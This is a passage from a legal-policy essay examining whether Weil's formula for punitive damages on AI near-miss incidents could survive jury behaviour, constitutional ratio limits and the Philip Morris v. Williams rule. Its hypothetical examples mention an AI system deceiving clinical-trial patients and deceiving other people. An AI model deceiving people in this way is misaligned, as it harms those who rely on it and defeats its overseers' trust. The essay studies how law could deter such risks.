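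Feigenson suggests that participants may have been thinking of the Ford Pinto, whose maker became notorious for such a calculation. A developer that estimated the chance of extinction and then released its system would probably remind them of the Pinto too. Under Weil's rule, developers pay for risks they should have known about as well as those they knew about, so in principle a careful developer is not disadvantaged by having estimated the risk, but it might be at a large disadvantage in front of a jury.

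Hindsight makes all these estimates harder. People tend to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, and Feigenson accepts that jurors are probably prone to this and that there is no reliable cure. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, doubts that the experiments show as much as the researchers believe. He obtained the data from one and found that some participants had been asked to answer as jurors and others as ordinary citizens, which could itself have changed their answers.

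In a near-miss case, hindsight could raise or lower the award. Jurors who have seen the system fail may think a catastrophe was more likely, which would raise the award. They may also think the near-miss was more likely, which would lower the award if the formula uses expected compensable harm. Schkade and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that hindsight could make awards too small under the standard multiplier.

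### The lawyer's request and the jury's discussion

In 1999, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne tested how the plaintiff's request affects awards. Their participants watched a 35-minute video about a toxic chemical spill for which a company had already paid $24.5 million in compensation and fines. The more the plaintiff's lawyer asked for, the more participants awarded. The researchers also varied where the two sides came from, and local plaintiffs received more than plaintiffs from out of state. Vidmar objects that nobody spoke for the company. In other experiments, awards fell when the defence suggested a lower figure, although a very low suggestion raised them.

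In a near-miss trial, each side's expert would offer a probability, and jurors might settle on a number in between. Suppose the plaintiff's expert puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and the developer's expert puts it at 1 in a billion. The simple average is about 1 in 2,000, which would add $40 trillion to the total. The midpoint in powers of ten is 1 in a million, which would add $80 billion. Jurors who took the simple average would in effect accept half the plaintiff's estimate, so the judge would have to explain the problem to them.

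Discussion can also raise awards. In a study published in 2000, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had more than 3,000 people decide individually and then deliberate in over 500 juries of six. Of the juries that awarded anything, 83% gave more than their median member had wanted beforehand, and 27% gave at least as much as any member had wanted. The awards also varied widely. In the five cases with the largest awards, the median was $10 million, but one jury in ten gave $510,000 or less and one in ten gave $29 million or more.

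Feigenson points out that jurors might have raised their figures because they heard good arguments they had not thought of. Vidmar thinks the materials were lopsided. In the one case summary he could examine, only two of the thirteen sentences gave the company's side. He also cites a more realistic simulation, in which actors performed a two-and-a-half-hour trial about beryllium poisoning. When that trial covered all the issues in one stage, juries could be expected to award less than individuals deciding alone. A near-miss trial would have well-paid lawyers on both sides, so it would resemble the longer simulation more than the short summary.

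### Real verdicts and Exxon's money

Exxon paid for much of this laboratory work. A jury had ordered the company to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and Exxon cited the research in its appeal. Schkade and colleagues disclose Exxon's support for the Phoenix study and say the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions. Viscusi also discloses an Exxon grant. On the other side of the dispute, Vidmar and the legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg drafted a Supreme Court brief in which 21 academics, including the two of them, argued that the experiments did not justify the researchers' broad claims about policy.

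Exxon's funding is a good reason to check the experiments' design, and critics have done so. One-sided case summaries could easily explain why awards were high or why deliberation raised them. They are a weaker explanation for the Phoenix result, the finding that matters most for Weil, because participants read equally one-sided summaries whichever probability they saw.

Studies of real verdicts are more reassuring. Eisenberg and his co-authors found in 1997 that juries rarely awarded punitive damages, and that the awards had a strong, statistically significant positive relationship with compensatory damages. In a later study of 45 large counties, they found no substantial evidence that judges and juries differed in how often they awarded punitive damages or in the basic ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Juries' awards did vary more than judges' for a given level of compensatory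 damages. Vidmar and Mary Rose examined 270 Florida punitive awards from 1988 to 2000 and found a median ratio of 0.7 to 1. At least half of the twenty largest awards ended in a reduced payment or none.

Feigenson accepts one of the book's objections to Eisenberg's method, that analysing the logarithms of awards makes them look less variable than they are. But the verdict studies also involve many more ordinary disputes, such as fraud, assault and drunk driving, with real evidence and two sets of lawyers. Further support comes from *The “Kettleful of Law” in Real Jury Deliberations*, in which Diamond, Murphy and Rose studied the deliberations of fifty real civil juries. The jurors paid substantial attention to the judge's instructions and, with some struggle, understood most of the law.

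This is good evidence that juries handle ordinary cases sensibly, but it does not carry over well to Weil's formula. Real punitive awards are fairly predictable largely because juries keep them in proportion to compensation. In the worked example, the formula requires punitive damages of 1,620 times the plaintiff's compensation, so a jury would have to abandon its best guide, the usual proportion. If it applied Florida's median ratio to her $2 million in compensation, it would award $1.4 million in punitive damages rather than $3.24 billion.

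### Whether the errors would cancel out

Weil told AXRP that he worries less about juries' mistakes than about other ways his proposal could fail, since juries already put a price on pain and suffering with help from experts. His argument that rough estimates are good enough holds only if juries' awards are not systematically too high or too low and if they rise and fall with the risk. The experiments suggest that awards may not meet either condition.

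It is hard to say whether juries would award too much or too little on average. Their awards would be far too high if they reasoned from the worst case or averaged the experts' estimates, and far too low if they kept awards in proportion to compensation. These errors would cancel out only by luck.

The bigger problem is that awards may not vary with the risk. Suppose a developer can halve its system's chance of causing extinction, which would lower the total from $81 billion to $41 billion. If jurors' errors are merely random, the developer can still expect to pay about half as much. If jurors respond to probability as the Phoenix participants did, it will pay the same either way, so the award will give it no reason to make the system safer, even if awards are correct on average across the industry. If jurors award more against companies that studied the risk, developers will have a reason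 not to study it.

### Dividing the work between judge and jury

Courts can reduce some of these errors by splitting the trial into two parts, as many already do. In California, the judge must split the trial if the defendant asks, and jurors hear nothing about the amount of punitive damages until they have decided liability, compensation and whether the defendant deserves punishment. Florida has a similar rule, Arizona leaves the choice to the judge and Alabama holds a single trial. Splitting a near-miss case could keep testimony about extinction away from jurors while they decide whether the developer caused the injury. This would work best under Weil's proposal of strict liability with no recklessness requirement. But under current California law, the jury must decide on malice in the first part, and the plaintiff might need some of the catastrophe evidence to prove it.

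A special verdict would let the judge see which of the jury's answers had produced an absurd total. She could also offer jurors a short list of probabilities from the range she finds a reasonable developer could have chosen. That would give them a bounded scale, like the ones on which mock jurors agreed. The list would influence the jurors' choice, but so would anything the lawyers suggested, and lawyers who know the formula could still work backwards from the sum they want.

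Judges could also set the amount, as they do in Kansas. The judges in Viscusi's experiments made fewer mistakes than lay participants, but most of them still wanted to punish the airline when 290 people died, and Vidmar reports that Lempert's reanalysis found no sign that judges resist hindsight better. A judge's main advantages would be that she can appoint a neutral expert, take weeks over the arithmetic and publish her reasons. Schkade and colleagues suggest a larger change, moving such decisions from juries to administrators who accept the aim of deterrence. For AI, a legislature could let a specialist agency estimate each system's probability of catastrophe and leave compensation and the plaintiff's share to the jury. But this would give the government the hardest estimate, and Weil prefers lawsuits partly because he doubts that the government can match the developers' expertise.

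## Passing constitutional review of the size of the award

If a jury awards the plaintiff in the worked example $3.24 billion, the developer will ask the trial judge to reduce it, and will appeal if she refuses. Its best argument will be the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which the U.S. Supreme Court has used since the 1990s to limit punitive damages, even where state law allows more. Judges look closely at the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages and rarely allow more than 9 to 1, while the ratio here is 1,620 to 1.

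### How the limit developed

The U.S. Supreme Court was lenient at first. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, a ratio of 526 to 1. TXO, an oil company, had bought a worthless claim to a tract of land and sued over it to try to force Alliance to accept lower royalties. Alliance had spent the $19,000 defending itself. Justice John Paul Stevens, whose opinion only two other justices joined in full, compared the award with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked, possibly several million dollars.

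Three years later, the Court struck down an award as too large for the first time in decades. BMW had repainted a new car at a cost of about $600 and sold it to Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, without telling him. A jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages. Gore had justified that sum with an argument like Weil's, that BMW should pay $4,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 repainted cars it had sold across the country. Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million because most of the sales were in other states. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), five U.S. Supreme Court justices found even this grossly excessive, at 500 times the harm to Gore. They reasoned that a company is entitled to fair notice of how severe a penalty might be, and that no state may use punitive damages to set policy for the whole nation. Gore eventually received $50,000.

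The decision gave judges three guideposts:

- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was
- how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff
- how the award compares with the civil penalties for similar misconduct

The U.S. Supreme Court strengthened this review in *Cooper Industries, Inc. v. Leatherman Tool Group, Inc* (2001). Cooper had advertised its pocket tool with photographs of a modified Leatherman, and a jury had awarded $50,000 in compensation and $4.5 million in punitive damages. The Court told appeals judges to decide for themselves whether such an award is constitutional, without deferring to the trial judge. The appeals court then applied that standard and cut the punitive award to $500,000, according to MDWiki's *Cooper Industries, Inc. v. Leatherman Tool Group, Inc*. Justice Stevens also considered the economists' view that punitive damages should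 be set for optimal deterrence. He thought this might be attractive as policy, but objected that juries do not normally calculate damages that way, citing experiments by Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman. A special verdict based on Weil's formula would at least remove that objection.

*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), which FindLaw reproduces, is the most serious obstacle. Curtis Campbell caused a crash that killed one person and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, refused to settle the claims for his $50,000 policy limit and assured him that his assets were safe. After losing at trial, it told the Campbells they might want to put their house up for sale, though it later paid the whole judgment. Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation, partly because it reasoned that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 such cases.

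That was a version of Polinsky and Shavell's argument. Their rule would have put total damages at $50 billion, far more than the jury awarded. The Supreme Court replied that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. It held that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that where compensation is substantial, a ratio of 1 to 1 might be the most the Constitution allows. It suggested about $1 million for the Campbells. On reconsideration, Utah's court chose about $9 million, or 9 to 1, the highest whole-number ratio in single digits.

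The strictest ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, 1 to 1, comes from maritime law rather than the Constitution. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which an appeals court had already reduced from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and allowed $507.5 million, the same as the compensation. The justices were making federal maritime law, as judges do for accidents at sea, and chose 1 to 1 because studies put the median ratio in American verdicts below that. ABA Journal's *Will Court's 1-1 Ratio in Maritime Case Have Broad Punitives Impact?* reported that lawyers were speculating about a wider effect, though Justice David Souter had emphasised that the case was not a constitutional one. State courts need not follow the rule, but a developer would still quote its reasoning that even a bad man should be able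 to foresee what he stands to lose.

### Reprehensibility in the worked example

The Court calls reprehensibility the most important guidepost. Judges assess it by asking whether the harm was physical, whether the defendant recklessly disregarded other people's safety, whether the victim was financially vulnerable, whether the conduct was repeated, and whether the harm resulted from malice or deceit rather than an accident.

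Weil's formula includes none of this. If the developer was careful, the guidepost therefore supports a small award or none, however large the risk. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Gore* that liability alone does not establish the "high degree of culpability" that a substantial punitive award requires. The deceit in the clinical trial would also count for little, because the AI system, not the company, deceived the patients, unless someone at the company knew what the system was likely to do.

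A plaintiff who can prove recklessness is much better placed. If the developer's own staff had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system would kill a million people and the developer released it anyway, few judges would regard her injury as a mere accident. She would also avoid one of the mistakes that led the Supreme Court to overturn the Campbells' award, because her injury and the uninsurable risk would come from the same release of the same system. The Campbells' lawyers had presented 20 years of State Farm's practices around the country, most of them unrelated to the kind of claim at issue.

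### What a single-digit ratio would leave

The ratio guidepost is the main obstacle. The table applies several ratios to the plaintiff's $2 million in compensation and to the $50 million in harm that all the plaintiffs suffered.

| Ratio | Where it comes from | This plaintiff | All plaintiffs | Share of the $81 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | *Exxon*, and *State Farm* for substantial compensation | $2 million | $50 million | 0.06% |
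| 4 to 1 | "Close to the line" in an earlier case, *Haslip* (1991) | $8 million | $200 million | 0.25% |
| 9 to 1 | Highest whole-number single-digit ratio | $18 million | $450 million | 0.6% |
| 145 to 1 | Struck down in *State Farm* | $290 million | $7.25 billion | 9% |
| 500 to 1 | Struck down in *Gore* | $1 billion | $25 billion | 31% |
| 1,620 to 1 | Weil's formula | $3.24 billion | $81 billion | 100% |

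Even the awards the Court rejected as extreme would be far below the target. The shortfall is somewhat smaller in Weil's clinical trial example because the required ratio is lower. Each patient's $20 million in punitive damages is 200 times her $100,000 in compensation. At 9 to 1, she would receive $900,000, and the company would pay $90 million in punitive damages in total, or 4.5% of the $2 billion.

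The award's ratio to compensatory damages is a bigger problem than its size. In *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020), a Missouri appeals court upheld about $1.6 billion in punitive damages in a suit over talcum powder because the plaintiffs had $500 million in compensatory damages. For the $81 billion award to stay within a 9 to 1 ratio, the near-miss would have to cause at least $9 billion in compensable harm. Harm on that scale would no longer count as a near-miss, and it would come close to the limit of the largest insurance policies Weil has found.

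A capped award would also give the developer the wrong incentives. If the developer halves its system's chance of causing extinction, Weil's total falls from $81 billion to $41 billion, but the capped total stays at $450 million unless the same precaution also prevents ordinary injuries. A cheap filter that halves ordinary injuries but leaves the extinction risk unchanged would halve the capped total. Weil divides by the total compensable harm partly to stop developers from profiting in this way. The ratio limit removes that protection, so a company could reduce its damages by suppressing the injuries that warn of the larger risk.

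### Counting harm that might have happened

*TXO* is the most promising precedent for a near-miss plaintiff. In that case, the Court asked whether the award bore a reasonable relationship to "the harm likely to result" as well as the harm that occurred. *Gore* and *State Farm* both kept potential harm as part of the ratio guidepost.

How much this helps depends on whose potential harm a judge counts and whether the judge adjusts it for probability. If the catastrophe had happened, the plaintiff could have lost her life, which agencies value at $10 million. Added to her $2 million, that makes $12 million, and 9 times $12 million is $108 million. But the harm in *TXO* was what would have followed if a deliberate fraud had succeeded. Extinction at odds of 1 in a million is not "likely" to result from anything, so a judge might weight it by its probability. The plaintiff's share of the $81 billion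 in expected harm would then be about $10, and her award would barely change.

The result is very different if the judge counts everyone the developer endangered. The expected harm to all of them is $81 billion, so an $81 billion award would be proportionate, with a ratio of about 1 to 1, and would satisfy even the rule in *Exxon*. However, the Court has described the relevant harm as harm to the plaintiff, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit.

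*TXO* also depended on the company's bad faith. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who voted to uphold the award, thought the case was close and relied on TXO's malice. A developer that made an honest but poor estimate of a risk has done nothing comparable.

### Outrageous conduct with small losses

Second, *State Farm* leaves room for a higher ratio when a "particularly egregious act" causes only a small economic loss. *Gore* does the same when an injury is hard to detect or the harm is hard to value. The best-known use of the exception is *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), in which a Chicago motel knowingly rented out rooms infested with bedbugs. A federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 for each of two guests, who had each received $5,000 in compensation, a ratio of 37 to 1.

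The exception might suit the Hugging Face break-in, where the claimants' losses were probably small and the alleged conduct serious. It does not suit the plaintiff with $2 million of harm, since the Court thought $1 million was substantial. It also allows the highest ratios only where the harm is small, so the awards stay small. If a near-miss did only $5,000 of harm to one person, the formula would still require $81 billion, but a ratio of 37 to 1 would give her $185,000. The exception exists to make small wrongs worth suing over, which takes far smaller awards than charging defendants for the risk of a catastrophe.

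### The penalties legislatures have chosen

Under the remaining guidepost, judges compare the award with civil penalties, because they owe "substantial deference" to legislators' judgments about what a wrong deserves. In *Gore* the maximum state fine was $2,000, and in *State Farm* the most comparable fine was $10,000.

Two state laws now set penalty amounts for advanced AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These apply to large developers that fail to publish required safety documents, make false statements about catastrophic risk, fail to report a serious incident or break their own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a version with maximums ten times as high.

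The $3.24 billion award is 3,240 times California's maximum penalty, a smaller multiple than the 14,500 in *State Farm* but larger than the 1,000 in *Gore*. Even the $18 million award is 18 times the maximum. A plaintiff would answer that these laws mostly punish failures to disclose, which are much less serious than endangering millions of people. But the developer has a strong reply, because the California legislature chose the $1 million maximum with catastrophes in mind, which it defined as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

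A statute that fixed a higher sum would probably help an award survive constitutional review. In *Arizona v. ASARCO* (2014), a sexual harassment case, a jury awarded $1 in nominal damages and $868,750 in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to the $300,000 maximum under federal civil rights law. Eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, upheld the $300,000, which was 300,000 times the nominal damages. Congress had specified which conduct deserved punitive damages and the most an employer could pay, so the employer had fair notice.

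The Supreme Court has also been lenient towards fixed statutory penalties. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), it upheld a $75 award to a passenger whom a railway had overcharged by 66 cents, reasoning that a penalty for breaking a public law need not be proportional to the private loss. The test is whether the penalty is "wholly disproportioned to the offense".

No court has applied these precedents to an award near $81 billion, and far smaller sums have made judges uneasy. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reviewed $925 million in statutory damages, $500 for each of about 1.85 million robocalls, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the total was unconstitutionally severe. If the money went to the state as a fine, the developer could invoke the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, which has applied to the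 states since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019).

Legislators would also have to choose between a fixed sum and a formula. A fixed sum, say $1 billion for each qualifying near-miss, gives clear notice but doesn't fall when the developer makes its system safer. An award under Weil's formula does fall, but plausible errors in the inputs could put it anywhere from $3.6 million to $3.2 trillion for one plaintiff. With a range that wide, a court would have trouble finding that the developer had notice of the amount. A statute could narrow the range by having an agency publish each system's risk estimate before release, so that the developer would know roughly what a near-miss would cost.

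### Recent decisions on the ratio

Lower courts still treat a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation as the working limit, though they don't reliably hold large awards to 1 to 1. In *Anderson v. Monsanto*, three people blamed the weedkiller Roundup for their cancers, and a jury awarded $61.1 million in compensation and $1.5 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to exactly nine times the compensation, about $550 million, and the Missouri Court of Appeals affirmed in May 2025. The same month, a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld a 6 to 1 ratio in another Roundup case, *Caranci v. Monsanto*, with $150 million in punitive damages and $25 million in compensation.

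In September 2025, the federal appeals court in New York upheld E. Jean Carroll's defamation award against Donald Trump, which included $65 million in punitive damages and $18.3 million in compensation, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. Since courts allowed ratios above 1 to 1 on compensation of $18.3 million and $61.1 million, the plaintiff in the worked example can realistically hope for 9 to 1 if she can show serious misconduct. These decisions would not support a ratio of 20 to 1, let alone 1,620 to 1.

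Juries still go far beyond the limit. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *When does $5,000,000 not equal $5,000,000?* (2026) describes a federal verdict for a worker whose employer fired her after she complained of harassment. She won $75,000 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 67 to 1, and the blog predicts that the punitive award "will never last". Law360's *Hotel Co. Looks To Knock Out $30M Award In Trafficking Case* reports that a Georgia hotel owner asked a judge to cut $30 million to $250,000, also citing Supreme Court precedent. Many states impose lower ceilings, and Tesla relied on Florida's in the Benavides case.

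### What would have to change

Clarence Thomas is the only justice from 2003 who remains on the Court, and he would remove the limit. In his dissent in *State Farm*, he wrote that the Constitution "does not constrain the size of punitive damages awards". Five years later, in *Exxon*, he joined Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence, which accepted the earlier cases as precedent but maintained that they were wrong. He holds more broadly that the Due Process Clause protects no substantive rights of this kind, a view he repeated in the 2022 abortion case *Dobbs*. Chief Justice John Roberts joined the majority in both *Exxon* and *Philip Morris*. Most of the other current justices have written little or nothing on the question, so a prediction from their general views would be a guess.

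Overruling the line of cases would help Weil's proposal more than any other single change, though states could still cap awards themselves. He does not assume it will happen. He concedes that courts have no precedent for basing punitive damages on a catastrophe that never occurred, and that allowing it would be asking a lot of them. Trout, citing Weil's discussion of the constitutional cases, warns that the award may violate the Due Process Clause and would require a major shift in doctrine that affects all of tort law.

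Weil prefers legislation, but it solves only part of the problem. A state legislature can drop the recklessness requirement, write the formula into law and give developers years of notice, but it cannot exempt the resulting awards from the Fourteenth Amendment. Congress is in a stronger position because it can make rules for the whole country, which removes the objection in *Gore* that one state was regulating the others. The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee would still apply.

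Short of overruling its cases, the Supreme Court could uphold the formula by accepting that the harm in the ratio includes the expected harm to everyone the developer put at risk. It moved in that direction in *TXO* when it looked beyond the loss that had occurred. But it would also have to count harm to the public, not just to the plaintiff, which it refused to do in *Philip Morris*.

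## Charging for risks to people outside the lawsuit

Even without a limit on the ratio, the plaintiff in the worked example would face the rule from *Philip Morris v. Williams* that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Almost all of her $3.24 billion reflects a risk to such people.

### The Williams case

Jesse Williams of Oregon smoked, mostly Marlboros, from the early 1950s until he died of lung cancer in 1997. His widow sued Philip Morris on behalf of his estate, and the jury found that the company had deceived him about the danger. It awarded about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 97 to 1. Her lawyer had asked jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over 40 years.

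Philip Morris had asked the judge to tell jurors that they could consider harm to those other smokers when deciding what award bore a reasonable relationship to Williams's injury, but could not punish the company for that harm, because the others could sue for themselves. The judge refused. She later cut the punitive award to $32 million, but Oregon's appeal courts restored the full amount.

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007, Justia), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the Oregon ruling by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion gave three reasons. A company cannot defend itself against absent victims, for example by showing that a particular smoker knew the danger. Jurors would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly each was hurt. The Court also found no authority for punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Jurors may still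 consider that harm when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, since endangering many people is usually worse than endangering a few. Where jurors might confuse this with punishing the company for the harm itself, the state court must protect the company if it asks.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, regarded punitive damages as a sanction for the public harm that a defendant has "caused or threatened". He argued that a murderer whose bomb also injures dozens of bystanders deserves a heavier punishment than one who hurts only his target. He could not see how jurors could raise an award because of harm to strangers without punishing the company for that harm. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, thought the Oregon courts had followed the existing rules. She could not tell how jurors could have used harm to others under the instruction Philip Morris wanted.

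Philip Morris established the rule but still had to pay the punitive damages. When the case returned to Oregon, the state's highest court upheld the $79.5 million award again. *Williams v. Philip Morris Inc* (2008) held that the trial judge had been right to refuse the instruction because other parts of it misstated state law. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case once more but dismissed it in March 2009 without deciding it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Williams*. The company then paid the estate 40% of the punitive award, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's blog post *Oregon Supreme Court rules against Philip Morris (again)* (2011). Oregon law gives the other 60% to the state, and the company fought over that $47.7 million until it lost in December 2011.

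### The plaintiff's own risk is worth about $10

Courts may consider the harm a defendant could have caused, but Breyer wrote that in the earlier cases this meant "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". A near-miss plaintiff's award would then have to reflect only the risk that the developer imposed on her.

In the worked example, the plaintiff had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying in an extinction, which is worth $10 at $10 million a life. The other disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would have killed a million of the world's 8 billion people, or one in 8,000. Her chance of dying in it was therefore 1 in 80 million, worth about 13 cents. Charging the developer only for her own risk would add $10.13 to her $2 million in compensation, instead of $3.24 billion. Even if she lived in a city of a million people that the second disaster would have wiped out, the added charge would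 be only $1,010.

She could argue that the rule does not fit her case. The strangers in *Williams* were smokers with real injuries, and the company might have had a different defence against each of them. Nobody died in the AI near-miss, so the developer has no individual defences to lose, and it can contest the probability of a catastrophe in full at her trial. Because *Williams* involved actual harm to strangers, a court could also treat Breyer's sentence about potential harm as a non-binding side remark.

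However, Breyer's second reason applies more strongly to her than to Mrs Williams, because her jury would have to estimate both how many people might have died and how likely it was that anyone would. Lower courts usually follow the Supreme Court's explanations of its own cases, so they will probably adopt the $10 reading.

### Using the risk to show how bad the conduct was

The *Williams* decision does let her tell the jury about the risk of catastrophe. Breyer accepted that a lawyer may argue that conduct which harmed no one else "nonetheless posed a grave risk to the public", which fairly describes a near-miss. Jurors who believed that argument could treat the developer's conduct as more reprehensible.

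This would help her get a larger award within the usual ratios, perhaps $18 million instead of $2 million, but it would not let jurors charge for the risk itself. A special verdict based on Weil's formula would make the breach obvious, because jurors would write down how many strangers might have died and the judge would multiply that number into the award. Jurors who reached the same result under a vague instruction would leave much less evidence of the breach.

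Critics doubt that jurors can keep the two uses apart. The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky called the decision an "incoherent mess" in *Smoky Logic* (2007). Anthony Sebok, another law professor, pointed out that jurors who raise an award because of how a company treated strangers must still judge claims that no court has tried. *Punitive Damages in an Era of Consolidated Power* (Zubrzycki 2020) places the case in a line of decisions that have moved control over punitive damages from juries and states to appeal judges.

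Courts have mostly enforced the rule through jury instructions. In *Schwarz v. Philip Morris* (2010), a suit over low-tar cigarettes, the Oregon Supreme Court required instructions on harm to others to cover both the permitted and the forbidden uses of that evidence. It ordered a new trial on punitive damages, which the first jury had set at $150 million on top of $169,000 in compensation. The second jury awarded $25 million in 2012.

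According to Horvitz & Levy, California courts would not have let a judge refuse the Philip Morris instruction just because parts of it were wrong. In *Bullock v. Philip Morris*, a jury awarded one smoker $28 billion in punitive damages after her lawyer compared deaths from smoking with those in the September 11 attacks. The trial judge cut this to $28 million. In 2008 an appeal court ordered a new trial on the amount because the judge had refused an instruction about harm to others. The next jury awarded $13.8 million.

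Both second juries awarded far less than the first juries had. The new instructions may have contributed, but the trials were held years apart and other differences could explain the drop. A judge would have to tell jurors, on request, not to punish a California-based developer for endangering people outside the lawsuit. If the court treats Weil's formula as punishment, applying it would require jurors to do what this instruction forbids.

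### Colby's defence of the rule

Thomas Colby, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks the Court reached the right result for the wrong reasons. Colby (2008) argues in *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams* that Breyer's concerns about absent victims are too broad, because they would also apply to criminal sentencing. Criminal courts already sentence companies for fraud by multiplying the approximate number of victims by the average loss, without hearing a defence to each victim's claim.

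Colby himself argues that punishing wrongs against society is the job of criminal law, which gives defendants protections such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Defendants lose those protections when a private plaintiff seeks the same punishment in a civil suit. In his view, she may seek punishment only for the wrong to herself, which he calls a legal form of private revenge. He finds support in nineteenth-century cases, such as an 1857 decision in which California's Supreme Court rejected an instruction that let jurors punish a stagecoach company to protect future passengers.

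On Colby's view, jurors may consider harm to others only for what it reveals about how the defendant treated the plaintiff. If a manufacturer knew that its televisions had already caused fires, selling one to the plaintiff was worse. Similarly, a near-miss plaintiff could show that the developer had seen its system deceive other people before it deceived her. But the danger to the rest of humanity would usually be irrelevant, so Colby's rule is narrower than Breyer's.

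The legal scholars Akhil Amar and Arthur McEvoy objected that Colby's history neglects the many early cases that justified punitive damages as deterrence. Colby concedes that his earlier work was incomplete, but replies that courts came to treat the public benefit as a side effect once they faced the constitutional problem. Guido Calabresi, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, makes the more basic objection that punitive damages have always served several purposes, so it is a mistake for the Supreme Court to impose one academic theory of them on every state.

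### Charging a price instead of punishing

If Weil's award is a punishment, Colby's theory would condemn it, because endangering everyone alive is a wrong against the public. But the theory limits only punishment. Colby counts a remedy as punishment if it is meant to stop some conduct altogether, but not if it is meant to make a company pay what its conduct costs others. He also separates remedies that protect the plaintiff against the defendant from those that protect the public against everyone who might act the same way.

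| Aim of the remedy | Protecting the plaintiff | Protecting the public |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the conduct altogether | Ordinary punitive damages, allowed | Criminal punishment, not allowed in a civil suit |
| Make the company pay the cost | Not punishment, allowed | Not punishment, allowed |

Weil's formula belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. A developer that expects a new system to earn more than the risk costs may release it and pay, and Weil defends such awards as deterrence. Colby also suggests that a state creating this kind of remedy should drop the word "punitive" and the requirement of a guilty state of mind, bar lawyers from arguing for retribution, and give jurors a formula. The state would tell jurors to make the defendant bear the whole cost of the harm it causes and no more.

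Weil's proposal already includes most of this, except the name. If courts accepted the new name, the ratio limits might not apply either, because they cover only punitive damages.

There are good reasons to doubt that courts would accept it. Colby admits that the opposite reading is understandable if Breyer's reasons are taken at face value, and several scholars he cites believe *Williams* stops states from using damages this way. A company forced to pay for harm to strangers may want to raise defences against their claims whether the law calls the payment a punishment or a price. Colby also cites a footnote in *Cooper* as a sign that the Court would analyse such a scheme differently. In FindLaw's text, the Court left open only whether appeal judges would still review the amount afresh.

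Colby was also writing about costs that a company has imposed on people. A developer would object that a catastrophe that never happened imposed no cost, so a charge for it must be a penalty. Weil could reply that the risk was real when the developer took it, and that over many releases the charges would match the harm. This argument works as economics, but no court has accepted it for damages of this kind. It also depends on the accuracy of the jury's estimate, since an award ten times too high would far exceed the cost and again look like punishment.

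*Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) proposes a related approach, in which part of the award compensates people outside the suit. It has the same difficulty here, because those people have not been hurt.

### Letting the state bring the claim

The *Williams* rule bars punishing a company on behalf of people whom no party to the case represents. A state can represent its residents, so it could sue a developer for endangering them. At $10.13 per person, the risk to California's 39 million residents comes to about $395 million. The risk to everyone in the United States comes to about $3.4 billion, so about 96% of the $81 billion is for risk to people in other countries.

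A legislature could avoid counting the people endangered by setting a civil penalty for the release itself, and Congress could set one nationwide. The statute would have to define the violation carefully. In *Cooper*, the companies disagreed about whether thousands of pieces of promotional material showing Leatherman's tool would count as thousands of violations of Oregon's trade law or as one. For a release that endangered 8 billion people, a penalty of $10 per violation would total $80 billion if each person counted separately, and $10 if the release counted once.

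Lawmakers could instead let everyone exposed to the risk sue for a fixed sum. Federal courts would probably dismiss these claims. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that those whose files had never been sent to anyone else could not recover damages in federal court, because a risk that had not materialised was not a concrete injury. State courts do not have to follow that rule.

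A public penalty has one large advantage over Weil's remedy, which is that it doesn't need an injured plaintiff. It could cover an incident like the UK AI Security Institute's test, which caused no loss for anyone to sue over. But the government would have to decide to bring the case, and Weil likes private suits partly because victims have their own reasons to sue. A statute could keep some of that motive by letting private people sue for the penalty in the state's name. California already lets workers do this under its employment law, and they share 35% of the civil penalties.

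## Working within state law or changing it

Many states restrict punitive damages more tightly than the U.S. Supreme Court does, so a developer may be able to defeat a large award without a constitutional argument. Depending on which state's law applies, the plaintiff with $2 million of harm could recover no punitive damages, a few million dollars, or as much as the federal limits allow.

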